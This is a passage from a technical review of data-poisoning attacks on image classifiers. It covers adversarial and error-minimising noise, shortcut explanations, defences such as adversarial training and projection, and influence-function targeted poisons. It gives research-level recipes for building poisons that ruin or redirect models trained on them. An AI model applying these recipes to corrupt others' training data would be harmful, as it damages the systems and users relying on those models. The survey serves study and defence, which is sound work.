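Ilyas and colleagues perturbed every image of class $Y$ towards the next class in a fixed list, $Y+1$, and labelled it $Y+1$. Their new network gave 43.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images the true label. Now suppose that someone subtracts one from every label in that training set. The images stay the same, and training treats labels as arbitrary names, so it produces the same network with its outputs renamed:

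- If images of class $Y$, perturbed towards $Y+1$, carry the label $Y+1$, the network tends to predict $Y$ for a clean image of class $Y$.
- If the same images carry the label $Y$, the network tends to predict $Y-1$ for a clean image of class $Y$.

In the second case every label is correct and the perturbations are too faint to notice, so this is clean-label poisoning.

Suppose an attacker perturbs pictures of dogs towards the class "cat" but leaves them labelled "dog". Each picture gains a faint pattern that normally goes with cats. The attacker has also pushed the real cats towards some other class, so the cat pattern now appears mostly under the label "dog", and the victim model learns it as a sign of a dog. A clean photograph of a cat naturally contains the same pattern, so the model labels it "dog". In general, if the attacker pushes each class $c$ towards $\pi(c)$, the model tends to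 label clean images of class $c$ as $\pi^{-1}(c)$, the class that was pushed towards $c$. In the mapping that Ilyas and colleagues used, birds are pushed towards cats and deer towards dogs, so the model tends to label clean cats "bird" and clean dogs "deer".

The derivation needs no new experiment, only the old results with the labels renamed. The victim would give 43.7% of clean images the previous label in the list. The network of Ilyas and colleagues gave 16.2% of clean images the next label, which becomes the correct one after renaming, so the victim's accuracy would be 16.2%, compared with 95.3% for training on clean images.

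Nakkiran's relabelling results translate in the same way. His ordinary PGD perturbations at 8/255 would leave a victim network with 40.4% accuracy. The perturbations he designed to fool only one network would leave it with 75.9%, so they would make weak poisons. A poisoner depends on transfer, so on this account needs perturbations containing patterns that other networks also learn.

Nakkiran expected that an attacker could force any permutation of the labels, such as swapping cats and dogs, but he did not train a network on correctly labelled poisons. His argument also does not establish how far a stronger attack could lower the victim's accuracy.

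### An ordinary attack on a fixed model

Fowl and colleagues ran the missing experiment two years later. They avoided differentiating through the victim's training by removing it from the two-level problem. The attacker trains one crafting model on clean data, freezes its weights $\theta^*$, and solves

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;\sum_i L\left(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),\,y_i\right)$$

This is the problem an attacker solves at test time, applied to the training images. The terms no longer depend on each other, so the attacker can perturb each image separately. In a class-targeted version, the attacker picks a wrong class $g(y)$ for each class $y$ and minimises $L(F(x_i+\delta_i;\theta^*),g(y_i))$ instead. Either way, the victim receives the perturbed images with their original, correct labels.

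Fowl and colleagues used 250 steps of PGD for each image, which takes about as much computation as training the crafting model for 250 passes through the data. During the attack, they also applied random image transformations of the kind used in training. This should help the perturbations remain effective when the victim randomly crops and flips the images.

The formula that replaces the two-level problem maximises the loss of a model that the victim will never use, on images that the victim's own model will be trained to fit. This does not guarantee that a network trained on those images will do badly on clean ones, but the relabelling experiment gives the reason to expect it.

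The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on clean CIFAR-10 images after training on data altered in different ways. Each pixel changes by at most 8/255.

| Alteration of the training images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|
| None | 94.56% |
| Random noise | 90.52% |
| TensorClog (makes training gradients vanish) | 84.24% |
| Gradient alignment (steers training gradients towards the attacker's goal) | 53.67% |
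| Error-minimising noise | 19.93% |
| Adversarial examples | 6.25% |

Random noise of the same size lowers the victim's accuracy by four percentage points, while adversarial perturbations lower it by 88. The margin over gradient alignment is less certain than the table suggests, because *Adversarial Examples Make Stronger Poisons* (Fowl, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021), an earlier workshop version of the paper, reported 36.83% for that method. The methods rank in the same order in both versions.

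The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. The same poisons, made with a ResNet-18, reduced the accuracy of four other kinds of network to between 6.1% and 11.0%. In the workshop version, PGD produced the strongest poisons, but FGSM and two other attacks also produced effective ones.

On ImageNet, Fowl and colleagues used class-targeted perturbations limited to 4/255, and the victim's accuracy fell from 66.56% to 3.57%. A model this inaccurate would be useless in practice, though it still does well above the 0.1% expected from guessing among 1,000 classes. On a face-recognition task, accuracy fell from 86% to 8%. Fowl and colleagues present the method partly as a way for owners to publish images that people can view but that are of little use for training, and they released a poisoned copy of ImageNet for others to test.

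### What the victim learns

Adversarial poisons let the victim learn from its training data, whereas TensorClog tries, roughly speaking, to stop it from learning at all. The ResNet-18 fitted 99.99% of its poisoned training images, so its training appeared to have gone well. But when Fowl and colleagues tested it on the clean originals of those images, it classified only 6.16% correctly. The originals are adversarial examples for this network, because it misclassifies nearly all of them even though they differ by no more than 8/255 per pixel from images it has memorised.

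Both accuracies are below the 10% that a network would get by guessing if it had learned nothing about clean images, so this victim must respond to something in those images that leads it away from the right answer.

In one test, Fowl and colleagues pushed all the images of each class towards a single other class, then recorded how a model trained on them classified clean images. The model's mistakes followed the attack's pattern, as in Nakkiran's derivation.

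They also reversed the derivation by giving the poisons the crafting model's predicted labels. For example, a perturbed dog image that the crafting model classified as a cat got the label "cat". The table below shows the accuracy of five victim models on clean CIFAR-10 images. "Soft labels" are the crafting model's probabilities for every class, and "single labels" are only its most probable class.

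| Training data | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | GoogLeNet | DenseNet-121 | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons, correct labels | 10.98% | 6.25% | 7.03% | 7.16% | 6.11% |
| Poisons, crafting model's soft labels | 75.88% | 75.69% | 73.57% | 70.26% | 69.46% |
| Poisons, crafting model's single labels | 74.95% | 78.98% | 77.72% | 78.55% | 74.33% |
| House numbers, crafting model's single labels | 31.13% | 30.19% | 40.71% | 40.31% | 34.18% |

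For the ResNet-18, changing only the labels raises accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%, or to 78.98% with single labels. To a person, almost all the new labels look wrong, because a successful attack gives an image a label that doesn't match what it shows. Both scores are higher than the 63.3% that Ilyas and colleagues reached with random targets. The larger perturbation budget may explain this, since 8/255 on every pixel allows an $\ell_2$ change of up to 1.74, compared with their 0.5.

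The last row is a control for Wallace's objection that the new network merely copies the crafting model. Fowl and colleagues used the CIFAR-10 crafting model to label SVHN's photographs of house numbers, which show no animals or vehicles, and trained new networks on those labeled photographs. These networks scored 30% to 41% on CIFAR-10.

So some of what the crafting model learned passes through its predictions alone. But the poisons do far better, and Fowl and colleagues conclude that the perturbed photographs contain useful features of the class they were pushed towards. House numbers are an imperfect control because they may lack many of the textures that the crafting model responds to, and so reveal less about it than ordinary photographs would. I think the gap between 30% and 79% is good evidence for useful features, but not a measure of how much they contribute.

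### A small model of the same effect

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, independently used class-targeted adversarial perturbations as poison. They also analysed a simple case that shows how a victim can fit poisoned data well and still fail on clean data. It resembles the weak-feature model of Tsipras and colleagues. Each input has one strong feature with mean $y$ and $d$ weak features with mean $\eta y$, all with normally distributed noise of variance 1. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean and answers with the sign of

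$$x_0+\eta\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

The attacker moves every weak feature by $2\eta$ against the label, so its mean becomes $-\eta y$. The strong feature stays as it was. On the poisoned data, the best classifier is now

$$x_0-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{d}x_i$$

With $\eta=0.01$ and $d=40{,}000$ weak features, the first classifier's score on clean data has a mean of $1+d\eta^2=5$ in the direction of the correct label and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+d\eta^2}\approx 2.24$, so it is 98.7% accurate. The second classifier is also 98.7% accurate on the poisoned data, and a victim who checked it there would see no sign of a problem. On clean data, however, its score has a mean of $1-d\eta^2=-3$, and its accuracy is about 9%.

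The strong feature still points to the right answer, but the weak features outweigh it. With only 10,000 weak features, they and the strong feature cancel out, and the victim is right half the time. With 1,000, its accuracy is about 80%, compared with about 85% without the poison. The poison is therefore most harmful when fragile features provide most of the evidence in the data.

### Fixed perturbations and recomputed ones

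Adversarial training does not ruin a network in this way, because the trainer keeps recomputing the perturbations. If the network begins to treat the cat pattern as a sign of a dog, the next run of PGD attacks the updated weights, so it stops adding that pattern to dogs and may remove it instead. A fragile pattern therefore can't remain a reliable guide to the label for long. In a poisoned dataset, the cat pattern stays under the label "dog" throughout training, so the victim network can learn to rely on it.

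Huang, Ma and colleagues tried nearly the same poison in *Unlearnable Examples* (2021), a few months before Fowl and colleagues. They ran 20 steps of PGD against a trained ResNet-18, with a limit of 8/255, and added a separate error-maximising perturbation to each CIFAR-10 training image. They reported that this could not stop a network from learning, so they developed error-minimising noise instead.

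Huang, Ma and colleagues found the failure understandable because networks are known to tolerate small error-maximising noise, and they cited the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues among their evidence. But that method recomputes the noise at every training step, so its success is weak evidence that networks tolerate noise that stays fixed.

It is harder to explain why their own fixed noise did so little harm. Fowl and colleagues used more steps and random transformations, but also report that a wide range of settings gives effective poisons. Tao and colleagues got a similar result with a different implementation, so the success of Fowl and colleagues is unlikely to have been a fluke.

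### A network that generates the noise

Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, had already shown that small perturbations to correctly labelled images can ruin a deep network's accuracy. They called their method a "training time analogy of adversarial examples". Unlike Fowl and colleagues, they included the victim's training in the optimisation problem. They trained a second network $g_\xi$, similar to an autoencoder, that takes an image and outputs the noise to add to it, rather than optimising each image's perturbation separately. The network's last layer multiplies values between −1 and 1 by ε, so the noise never exceeds the limit.

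The generator learns by watching an imaginary victim train. When Feng and colleagues updated both networks in alternation, neither settled down, so they separated the two stages:

1. Train a new classifier on images with the current generator's noise, and record its weights $\theta_i$ and its batch of images at every step.
2. Go back through the record. At each point, work out where one more training step on the noisy images would take the classifier:

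$$\theta'=\theta_i-\alpha_f\,\nabla_{\theta}L\left(f_{\theta_i}(x+g_\xi(x)),\,y\right)$$

3. Change the generator so that this step would leave the classifier with a higher loss on clean images:

$$\xi\leftarrow\xi+\alpha_g\,\nabla_\xi L\left(f_{\theta'}(x),\,y\right)$$

4. Start again with a fresh classifier, 500 times in all.

The gradient passes back through one training step rather than the whole run, compared with two steps in MetaPoison. Feng and colleagues also describe a version that avoids storing the record by updating a copy of the generator during the classifier's training.

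On MNIST, with the noise limited to 0.3, a network trained on the altered digits got 0.25% of clean test digits right, compared with 99.32% after ordinary training. Accuracy dropped suddenly once the limit exceeded 0.15. On CIFAR-10, with a limit of 0.032 (about 8/255), a small convolutional network's accuracy fell from 77.28% to 28.77%. On a two-class subset of ImageNet, with a limit of 0.1, accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The noise also spoiled training for other convolutional networks and, on MNIST, for a random forest and a support vector machine.

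Feng and colleagues then gave their trained classifiers the noise alone. The classifiers still predicted the correct class for 95% of MNIST test digits and 73% of CIFAR-10 test images. They had not been trained on the noise for these test images, so they must have learned a general rule connecting noise with labels, although Feng and colleagues describe the result as overfitting to the noise. The generator receives only the image and not its label, so it had also learned to tell the classes apart.

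An attacker can choose the victim's mistakes by making a small change to the objective. Feng and colleagues trained a generator on MNIST to shift every prediction to the next digit, and the victim labelled 79.7% of clean test digits as the next digit. Nakkiran derived the same kind of permutation from the relabelling experiment, but Feng and colleagues optimised for it directly and allowed perturbations large enough to be visible.

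Tao and colleagues compared the generator with a plain class-targeted PGD attack. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a ResNet-18 reached 94.62% accuracy when trained on clean data, 15.76% with the generator's noise and 15.70% with the PGD perturbations. In this comparison, modelling the victim's training brought no benefit and took nearly 200 times as much computing time. The generator's noise took 7,411.9 minutes to produce, while the PGD attack took 38.5 minutes, including the time to train the crafting model.

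Later methods kept the approach that needs less computation. *Self-Ensemble Protection* (2022) computes targeted perturbations against several saved stages of one training run, which gives the effect of a group of crafting models while training only one. In its own tests, this lowered the victims' average accuracy to 17.47%, compared with 45.10% for the best earlier method. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) still uses the class-targeted attack of Fowl and colleagues as a baseline, which it calls Targeted Adversarial Poisoning.

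### What a little clean data does

All of these accuracies come from victims who trained only on altered images. When Fowl and colleagues left 10% of the CIFAR-10 training data clean, the victim's accuracy recovered to 85.34%, compared with 82.30% from training on the clean 10% alone. Adding the poisoned images therefore raised accuracy by three percentage points, while clean images in their place would have raised it by about 12. In a mixed training set, the poison removes most of the benefit of training on the altered images but does not ruin the model.

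The derivation suggests why. The faint cat pattern is labeled "dog" in the poisoned images and "cat" in the clean ones, while the visible shape of a dog is labeled "dog" in both. Once the training set contains some clean images, only the visible content consistently matches the labels. Tao and colleagues saw a similar recovery on SVHN, where accuracy rose as they added clean images to the poisoned ones.

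*Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that existing attacks of this kind assume that the attacker can alter every training image. Feng and colleagues defended this assumption with the example of an organisation that must release its data for review but doesn't want the recipient to build a good model from it. The assumption suits such an owner, provided that the recipient has no clean data of the same kind and does not use adversarial training, which undoes most of the damage. An outside attacker usually fits it poorly, because someone who controls part of a company's training data could at most deprive the company of that part. A person who adds such noise to new photographs has a similar problem if older, unaltered ones are already online.

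## Whether these poisons work through real features or through shortcuts

In *Unlearnable Examples*, Huang and colleagues ruined training with noise that lowers a network's loss, and a few months later Fowl and colleagues ruined it with noise that raises the loss. Oddly, these opposite changes do similar damage.

Researchers have two explanations for why these poisons work. In the mislabelled-feature account, which follows from the relabelling experiment, the noise contains real features of one class, and the victim model learns to associate them with another. In the shortcut account, the noise is a simple pattern that indicates the label, and the model learns this pattern instead of the content of the picture. The pattern need not have anything to do with photographs.

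### Noise that lowers the loss

Huang and colleagues wanted people to be able to post photographs that companies could not use for training. They reasoned that a network learns by reducing its loss, so it has nothing to learn from an image whose loss is already close to zero. To find such error-minimising noise, they solve

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\min_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i)$$

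This is the objective of adversarial training with the inner maximum replaced by a minimum. The noise and the network now work towards the same goal, and the solution alternates between them:

1. Start a source network from random weights and train it for a few steps on the images with their current noise.
2. Run PGD on every image with the sign reversed, so that each step lowers the loss for the correct label.
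3. Repeat until the source network's error on the noisy images falls below a threshold.

The training in each round has to be short, because a source network that trained for longer would presumably learn to recognise the pictures themselves, and the noise would then add little.

The noise can differ from image to image or be the same for every image in a class. With a limit of 8/255, noise made separately for each CIFAR-10 image lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.77% to 19.93%, and noise shared within each class lowered it to 16.42%. On 100 ImageNet classes, shared noise lowered accuracy from 76.52% to 2.70%. Huang and colleagues also altered the photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in a face-recognition dataset, using noise computed from pictures of 100 other people. The trained system recognised the 50 people in 16% of their clean photographs, and everyone else in 86%.

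A victim network still has something to learn from these images. The loss is near zero for the source network, which has trained on the noise, but a victim starts from new random weights, so its loss is high at first and it has to learn something to reduce it. Huang and colleagues described their aim as making the network learn a strong correlation between noise and labels, but they believed that noise made separately for each image had no explicit correlation with the label.

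### A code that a linear classifier can read

In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that these poisons work through shortcuts. They trained a linear classifier on the noise alone, giving each piece of noise the label of the image it came from. The classifier fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise, the noise from Feng and colleagues' generator and the class-targeted adversarial perturbations, and 91.5% of the untargeted perturbations. A linear classifier trained on clean CIFAR-10 images fitted only 49.9% of them.

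Such noise is almost linearly separable, meaning one weighted sum of pixel values per class is enough to tell the classes apart. This makes it a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label during training but doesn't help on images the model is given later.

Invisible noise can affect a linear classifier's score more than the picture itself, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose every image of a class gets the same random pattern, which moves each of its 3,072 brightness values up or down by 8/255. If the classifier uses that pattern as its weights, the noise adds $3{,}072\times(8/255)^2\approx 3.0$ to the score. If the picture's values typically differ from the average picture by 0.25 and are unrelated to the pattern, they shift the score by only about $(8/255)\times 0.25\times\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 0.43$. The noise has the larger effect because each change has the same sign as its weight, so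 the small contributions add up, as in the linear view of adversarial examples.

The separability could still have been a by-product of attacks that work in some other way. To test this, Yu and colleagues made separable noise without using a network or any images. They assigned each class to a different corner of a high-dimensional cube, drew random points around that corner, and turned each coordinate into a uniform block of 8 by 8 pixels. The noise had an $\ell_2$ size of about 1.30, less than the 1.74 that a limit of 8/255 per pixel allows. A ResNet-18 trained on data poisoned with it reached 13.54% accuracy. The noise took under three seconds to make, compared with about an hour for error-minimising or adversarial noise on the same machine.

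Experiments by Yu and colleagues show that linear separability is not quite sufficient for a poison to work, although they conclude that it is. When they gave every pixel its own random value instead of using blocks, the noise was still separable, but the victim's accuracy on clean images stayed high. They suggest that blocks help the noise survive the random cropping and flipping in ordinary training, because neighbouring pixels within a block have the same value.

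Tao and colleagues show that a network can fail to learn anything useful from pictures when another visible cue identifies the class. They used images from earlier work that stack a handwritten digit on top of a CIFAR-10 picture, so that either half is enough to identify the class. A network trained on these images scored 99.9%, but only 49.1% when the digits were random, which is no better than guessing between two classes. After adversarial training in which the attacker could change only the digit, the network scored 91.2% on images with random digits.

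### Noise from a formula

If the victim needs only an easy code, an attacker should not need a crafting model at all. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, generate noise from a formula in which each value is a weighted sum of the values before it:

$$x_t=\beta_1x_{t-1}+\beta_2x_{t-2}+\dots+\beta_px_{t-p}$$

To make the noise for an image, the method fills the first two rows and columns with random numbers, then slides a 3 by 3 pixel window across the rest, computing the ninth value in each window from the other eight. Each class has its own weights $\beta$ for this calculation, with one set for each colour channel. The method then discards the starting rows and columns and scales the noise to an $\ell_2$ norm of 1. Two images of the same class get different noise because their starting numbers differ, but the noise in both follows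 the same local rule.

A convolutional network can easily detect such a rule. In the one-dimensional sequence 2, 4, 3, 3.5, 3.25, for example, each number from the third on is the average of the two before it. A filter with the weights 0.5, 0.5 and −1 gives zero everywhere on this sequence, and usually something else on a sequence that follows another rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set the weights of a three-layer convolutional network by hand, without any training, and it classified the noise perfectly.

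A formula generates the noise without a crafting model or access to the rest of the dataset, and the same sets of weights worked for CIFAR-10, SVHN and a third image dataset with ten classes. A ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned CIFAR-10 reached 13.77% accuracy. Because the formula ignores the images, it can't insert the features of another class, so the mislabelled-feature account does not explain this poison.

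Autoregressive noise also shows that a shortcut need not be linear. In a follow-up, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023) found that a linear classifier fitted only 39.58% of this noise, compared with 53.88% of clean images and at least 99.9% of the noise from every other method they tested. They suggest that simplicity is a better criterion than linear separability, since a small convolutional network can still separate the autoregressive noise.

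Later results point the same way. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) ranked poisoning methods by the linear separability of their noise and by the damage they did, and found almost no correlation (0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement). A measure based on mutual information (how much one quantity reveals about another) had a correlation of 0.78 with damage. The 0.03 may be low partly because so many methods have nearly separable noise that there is little difference to rank. The paper also lists AP, probably adversarial poisoning, as poorly separable, which conflicts with the 91.5% to 100% that Yu and colleagues measured.

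Several newer poisons use shortcuts other than noise. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes one that changes a few chosen pixels and another that blurs the images. It defines shortcut poisons as those an attacker can construct without gradients, and puts loss-raising and loss-lowering noise in separate categories. This is a sensible way to sort methods, but it does not establish how they work, because gradient-based noise can also act as a shortcut.

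### What victims learn about the pictures

The shortcut account explains why a victim model learns little from the pictures in its training data. It explains less about the model's behavior on clean images, which lack the code. If the model has learned only the code, its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images should be about 10%, the level of chance. Poisoning with random noise shared within each class produced almost exactly this accuracy, 10.03%, in the 2023 tests.

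The shortcut account only partly explains adversarial poisons. Models trained on them score below 10%, and their mistakes follow the attacker's choice of wrong classes. The mislabelled-feature account predicts this, but there would be no reason to expect it if the perturbations were only a meaningless code. The perturbations are also linearly separable, so both accounts can be true, because a pattern can be an easy cue during training and a real feature of the wrong class afterwards.

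Error-minimising noise might also contain real features, but of the right class. Tao and colleagues analysed this with the model of one strong feature and many weak ones. The attacker strengthens the weak features instead of reversing them, which changes their mean from $\eta y$ to $3\eta y$. The victim then relies on them too much. With $\eta=0.01$ and 10,000 weak features, this lowers accuracy on clean data from 92.1% to 89.7%, whereas reversing the features lowers it to 50%.

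Experiments show the same order. Tao and colleagues perturbed CIFAR-10 images to lower the loss of an ordinary, fully trained network. A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 61.35% accuracy, compared with 15.70% for adversarial perturbations of the same size. The noise of Huang and colleagues also lowers the loss, but it reduces accuracy much further, to 19.93%. This is probably because their source network starts from random weights and trains on the noise as it develops, so the network and the noise can settle on any pattern that identifies the label. A fixed, trained network instead responds to patterns it has already learned from photographs. Excess emphasis on correct features does not seem to be enough to explain the lower accuracy that Huang and colleagues found.

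The 2023 study by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested more directly what poisoned networks had learned. They froze each network's earlier layers and trained a new last layer on 5,000 clean images. If the network had learned features of real pictures, the new layer could use them. The researchers repeated this test for every stage of training and reported the best result.

| Noise in the training images | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy with a new last layer |
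|---|---|---|
| No training (random weights) | – | 35.97% |
| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 24.56% | 39.56% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 25.75% | 43.31% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 58.73% |
| Random, shared within each class | 10.03% | 66.79% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 7.96% | 69.99% |

Training on error-minimising noise gave the network features hardly better than an untrained network's. When the noise was shared within each class, the features were slightly worse (34.09%). Training on adversarial poisons produced much more useful features, although the networks trained on them had the lowest accuracy.

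The random and autoregressive results look similar to the adversarial one, but the networks' features developed differently during training. With random and autoregressive noise, the networks learned useful features in the first few passes through the data, then lost them as they came to rely on the noise. With adversarial poisons, the features kept improving throughout training, because learning real cat patterns under the label "dog" still helps a network learn useful image features, while learning a meaningless code does not.

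The mislabelled-feature account therefore best explains adversarial poisons. The shortcut account explains synthetic, random and autoregressive noise, and it better explains error-minimising noise. Most of the evidence comes from small images, and some poisons may work in both ways. For instance, the generator built by Feng and colleagues produces perfectly separable noise, but they could also train it to shift predictions on clean digits to the next digit, which a meaningless code could not do.

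Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also present the new last layer as a threat to privacy, since someone could use it to extract useful information from supposedly protected images. It is a weak attack in practice, because a person with 5,000 clean CIFAR-10 images could train on those alone. In Fowl and colleagues' experiments, that gave 82.30% accuracy, more than any of the repaired networks reached. The test is more useful for finding out what a victim network has learned.

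*Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, which makes poisons using only linear classifiers, compares the training gradients from poisoned images with those from clean ones. For every method it tested on CIFAR-10, the two were nearly at right angles within ten passes through the data. To a first approximation, a training step on poisoned images therefore barely changes the loss on clean ones. This is consistent with the network learning a shortcut that is irrelevant to clean images, but it is weak evidence, because two unrelated gradients in a network with millions of weights would also be nearly at right angles.

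### Why adversarial training helps

Adversarial training restores most of the lost accuracy, and Tao and colleagues give a short proof of why it should. Let $x$ be a clean image and $x'$ its poisoned version, at most ε away. Then $x$ is also at most ε away from $x'$, so it is one of the images that the inner attacker searches:

$$\max_{\|z-x'\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,z,y)\;\ge\;L(\theta,x,y)$$

The loss on the clean images therefore can't exceed the worst-case loss around the poisoned ones, so a trainer who lowers that worst-case loss also limits the loss on the clean images without seeing them.

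The proof holds whatever the noise contains, so the success of adversarial training does not favour either account. The proof requires the trainer's perturbation budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's, and the network to reach a low worst-case loss that also holds for new images. In practice, a smaller training budget can be enough. Against perturbations with an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, Tao and colleagues got the best results with a training budget of about 0.25 when each image had its own noise, and about 0.1 when the noise was random and shared within each class.

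Fowl and colleagues tested seven defences against their class-targeted poisons at 8/255 by training a ResNet-18 on the poisoned images. Adversarial training gave 83.01% accuracy, compared with 94.56% for ordinary training on clean images. The next best, at 24.61%, was differentially private training, which clips gradients and adds noise to them so that no single example has much influence. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, gave 15.86%, and blurring gave 11.94%. Pasting patches of one image into another, cutting patches out and adding random noise gave between 6.55% and 10.09%.

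Adversarial training is a computationally demanding remedy, however, and it lowers accuracy even when the training data isn't poisoned. Fowl and colleagues cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs was 76.13% after ordinary training and 47.91% after adversarial training.

### Poisons built to survive it

Error-minimising noise fails against adversarial training because the inner attacker can raise the loss again. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adds that attacker to the problem, looking for noise $\delta$ that keeps the loss low even after the worst further perturbation $\delta'$:

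$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\;\max_{\delta'}\;L(\theta,x+\delta+\delta',y)\right]$$

This protection was fragile. With different training settings, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues reached 87.07% accuracy by adversarial training on these images, about the same as on clean ones.

Wang, Wang and Wang (2021) noted in *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* that poisons crafted on an ordinary network consist largely of fragile features, which adversarial training teaches a network to ignore. So they crafted theirs on an adversarially trained network. This change alone lowered the victim's robust accuracy from about 50% to about 30%, while poisons of the same size from an ordinary network had almost no effect.

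The choice of wrong label also mattered. Pushing each image towards a random class still let the victim learn well, but pushing every image of a class towards the same other class cut robust accuracy to between 30% and 35%. The final method alternates between updating the noise and adversarially training the source network on the noisy images with the wrong labels. An adversarially trained victim then reached 56.52% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 0.57% under attack, compared with 85.14% and 51.71% without poison.

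These results extend the mislabelled-feature account from fragile features to robust ones, which can also poison a network if they appear consistently under the wrong label. But the poisons used changes of up to 32/255, four times the usual limit. Tao and colleagues' guarantee would cover changes this large only if the victim also trained with a limit of 32/255, which would lower its accuracy even further.

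### Taking the noise out

Cheaper defences try to remove the noise before training, and their successes and failures say more about how each poison works. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the poisoned images for 20 passes. If the noise is an easy linear code, the classifier's weights should end up resembling it. They collected directions at right angles to one another that span the weights of the ten classes in a matrix $Q$, and removed those directions from every image:

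$$x_r=(I-QQ^\top)\,x$$

This deletes ten of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the result in the ordinary way.

| Poison | No defence | Adversarial training | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.37% | 87.16% | 90.16% |
| Random, shared within each class | 10.03% | 86.36% | 90.37% |
| Yu and colleagues' synthetic noise | 25.75% | 86.18% | 87.99% |
| One changed pixel, shared within each class | 15.35% | 11.77% | 87.94% |
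| Error-minimising, separate for each image | 24.56% | 85.64% | 65.17% |
| Adversarial, class-targeted | 7.96% | 85.32% | 14.74% |
| Autoregressive | 13.77% | 84.09% | 13.03% |

Removing ten directions nearly cancels the effect of poisons that use a fixed linear code. It works better against them than adversarial training and takes far less compute. The one-pixel poison also confirms the limit of Tao and colleagues' proof. This poison changes the pixel by much more than 8/255, so the clean image lies outside the region that adversarial training searches, and adversarial training fails.

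The projection does not help against autoregressive noise, which has no linear code to remove. *Nonlinear Transformations Against Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) proposes nonlinear changes to the images for such cases. The results for adversarial perturbations are harder to explain, because a linear classifier can separate these perturbations perfectly when trained on them alone. Here, however, it is trained on perturbations mixed with the pictures, and it apparently fails to isolate them. Patterns that resemble real features may also be harder to isolate from photographs than an artificial code, though the experiment does not test this.

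Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that converting training images to greyscale or compressing them as JPEG files removes some poisons. Neither step changes much of what a person sees in a picture, so a victim could apply both without knowing whether anyone had poisoned the data. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) examined why compression works against poisons aimed at image generators that learn a new object from a few pictures. Before compression, the poison's changes to the pixels clustered around two values. After strong JPEG compression, they followed a single bell-shaped curve, like random errors, so the poison's pattern was largely gone.

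Yu and colleagues found that adding some clean images helps about as much against error-minimising and synthetic noise as it does against adversarial poisons. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports an exception, using a method that aims to raise the Bayes error, the error rate that even the best possible classifier cannot avoid. A network trained on only the clean half of a dataset reached 91.16% accuracy, but adding the poisoned images reduced this to 69.68%. Neither account readily explains this drop, because a code that appears only in the poisoned images should not stop a network from learning the clean half.

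## Targeted and backdoor poisons made with small perturbations

Availability poisons do little harm unless the attacker can alter nearly all of the training data. An attacker who controls only a few images can instead use targeted or backdoor poisoning, which hardly changes the model's overall accuracy. These poisons can also affect inputs that an evasion attacker can't modify. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) give the example of a shop that wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The shop can't edit those emails, but it can send its own to people whose mail is used to train the filter.

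Between 2017 and 2020, researchers published four ways to make targeted or backdoor poisons for image classifiers by slightly changing correctly labelled images. Like attacks on trained models, all four use gradients to make small changes to the pixels. Their objectives differ from those of attacks on trained models because the attacker doesn't care how the model classifies the altered image itself.

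### Estimating the effect of one training image

Instead of carrying derivatives back through the whole training run, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimated how a training pixel affects the final weights with a tool that statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to measure how much single data points affect a fitted model. If training has reached the lowest point of the average loss over $n$ examples, a small change $\delta$ to one image $x$ shifts that lowest point by

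$$\frac{d\theta}{d\delta}\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_x\nabla_\theta L(\theta,x,y)$$

The last factor describes how the image's training gradient changes with its pixels. The Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, measures how firmly the training set holds the weights in place. The same change in gradient moves the weights 100 times as far in a direction where the curvature is 0.01 as in one where it is 1. Multiplying the result by the gradient of the loss on a test image shows how to alter the training image so that this loss rises.

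The derivation assumes a convex loss, which deep networks don't have. Koh and Liang mostly avoided this problem by freezing every layer but the last of Inception v3, a network already trained on ImageNet. They retrained the last layer on 1,800 photographs to tell dogs from fish. For each test image, they moved one training image a small step along the sign of the influence gradient, projected it back within the limit and retrained the layer, repeating these steps up to 100 times.

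The network had classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. Altering a single training image flipped the answer on 335 of those, or 57%. Altering two flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one. Each test image had its own poisoned training set, but in one case a single altered training image flipped the answers for 16 of 30 photographs of Koh's dog in different poses.

The paper describes a limit under which the altered image had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original, so an ordinary 8-bit image file could not store the change. Shafahi and colleagues instead describe the limit as 2 of the 255 brightness steps.

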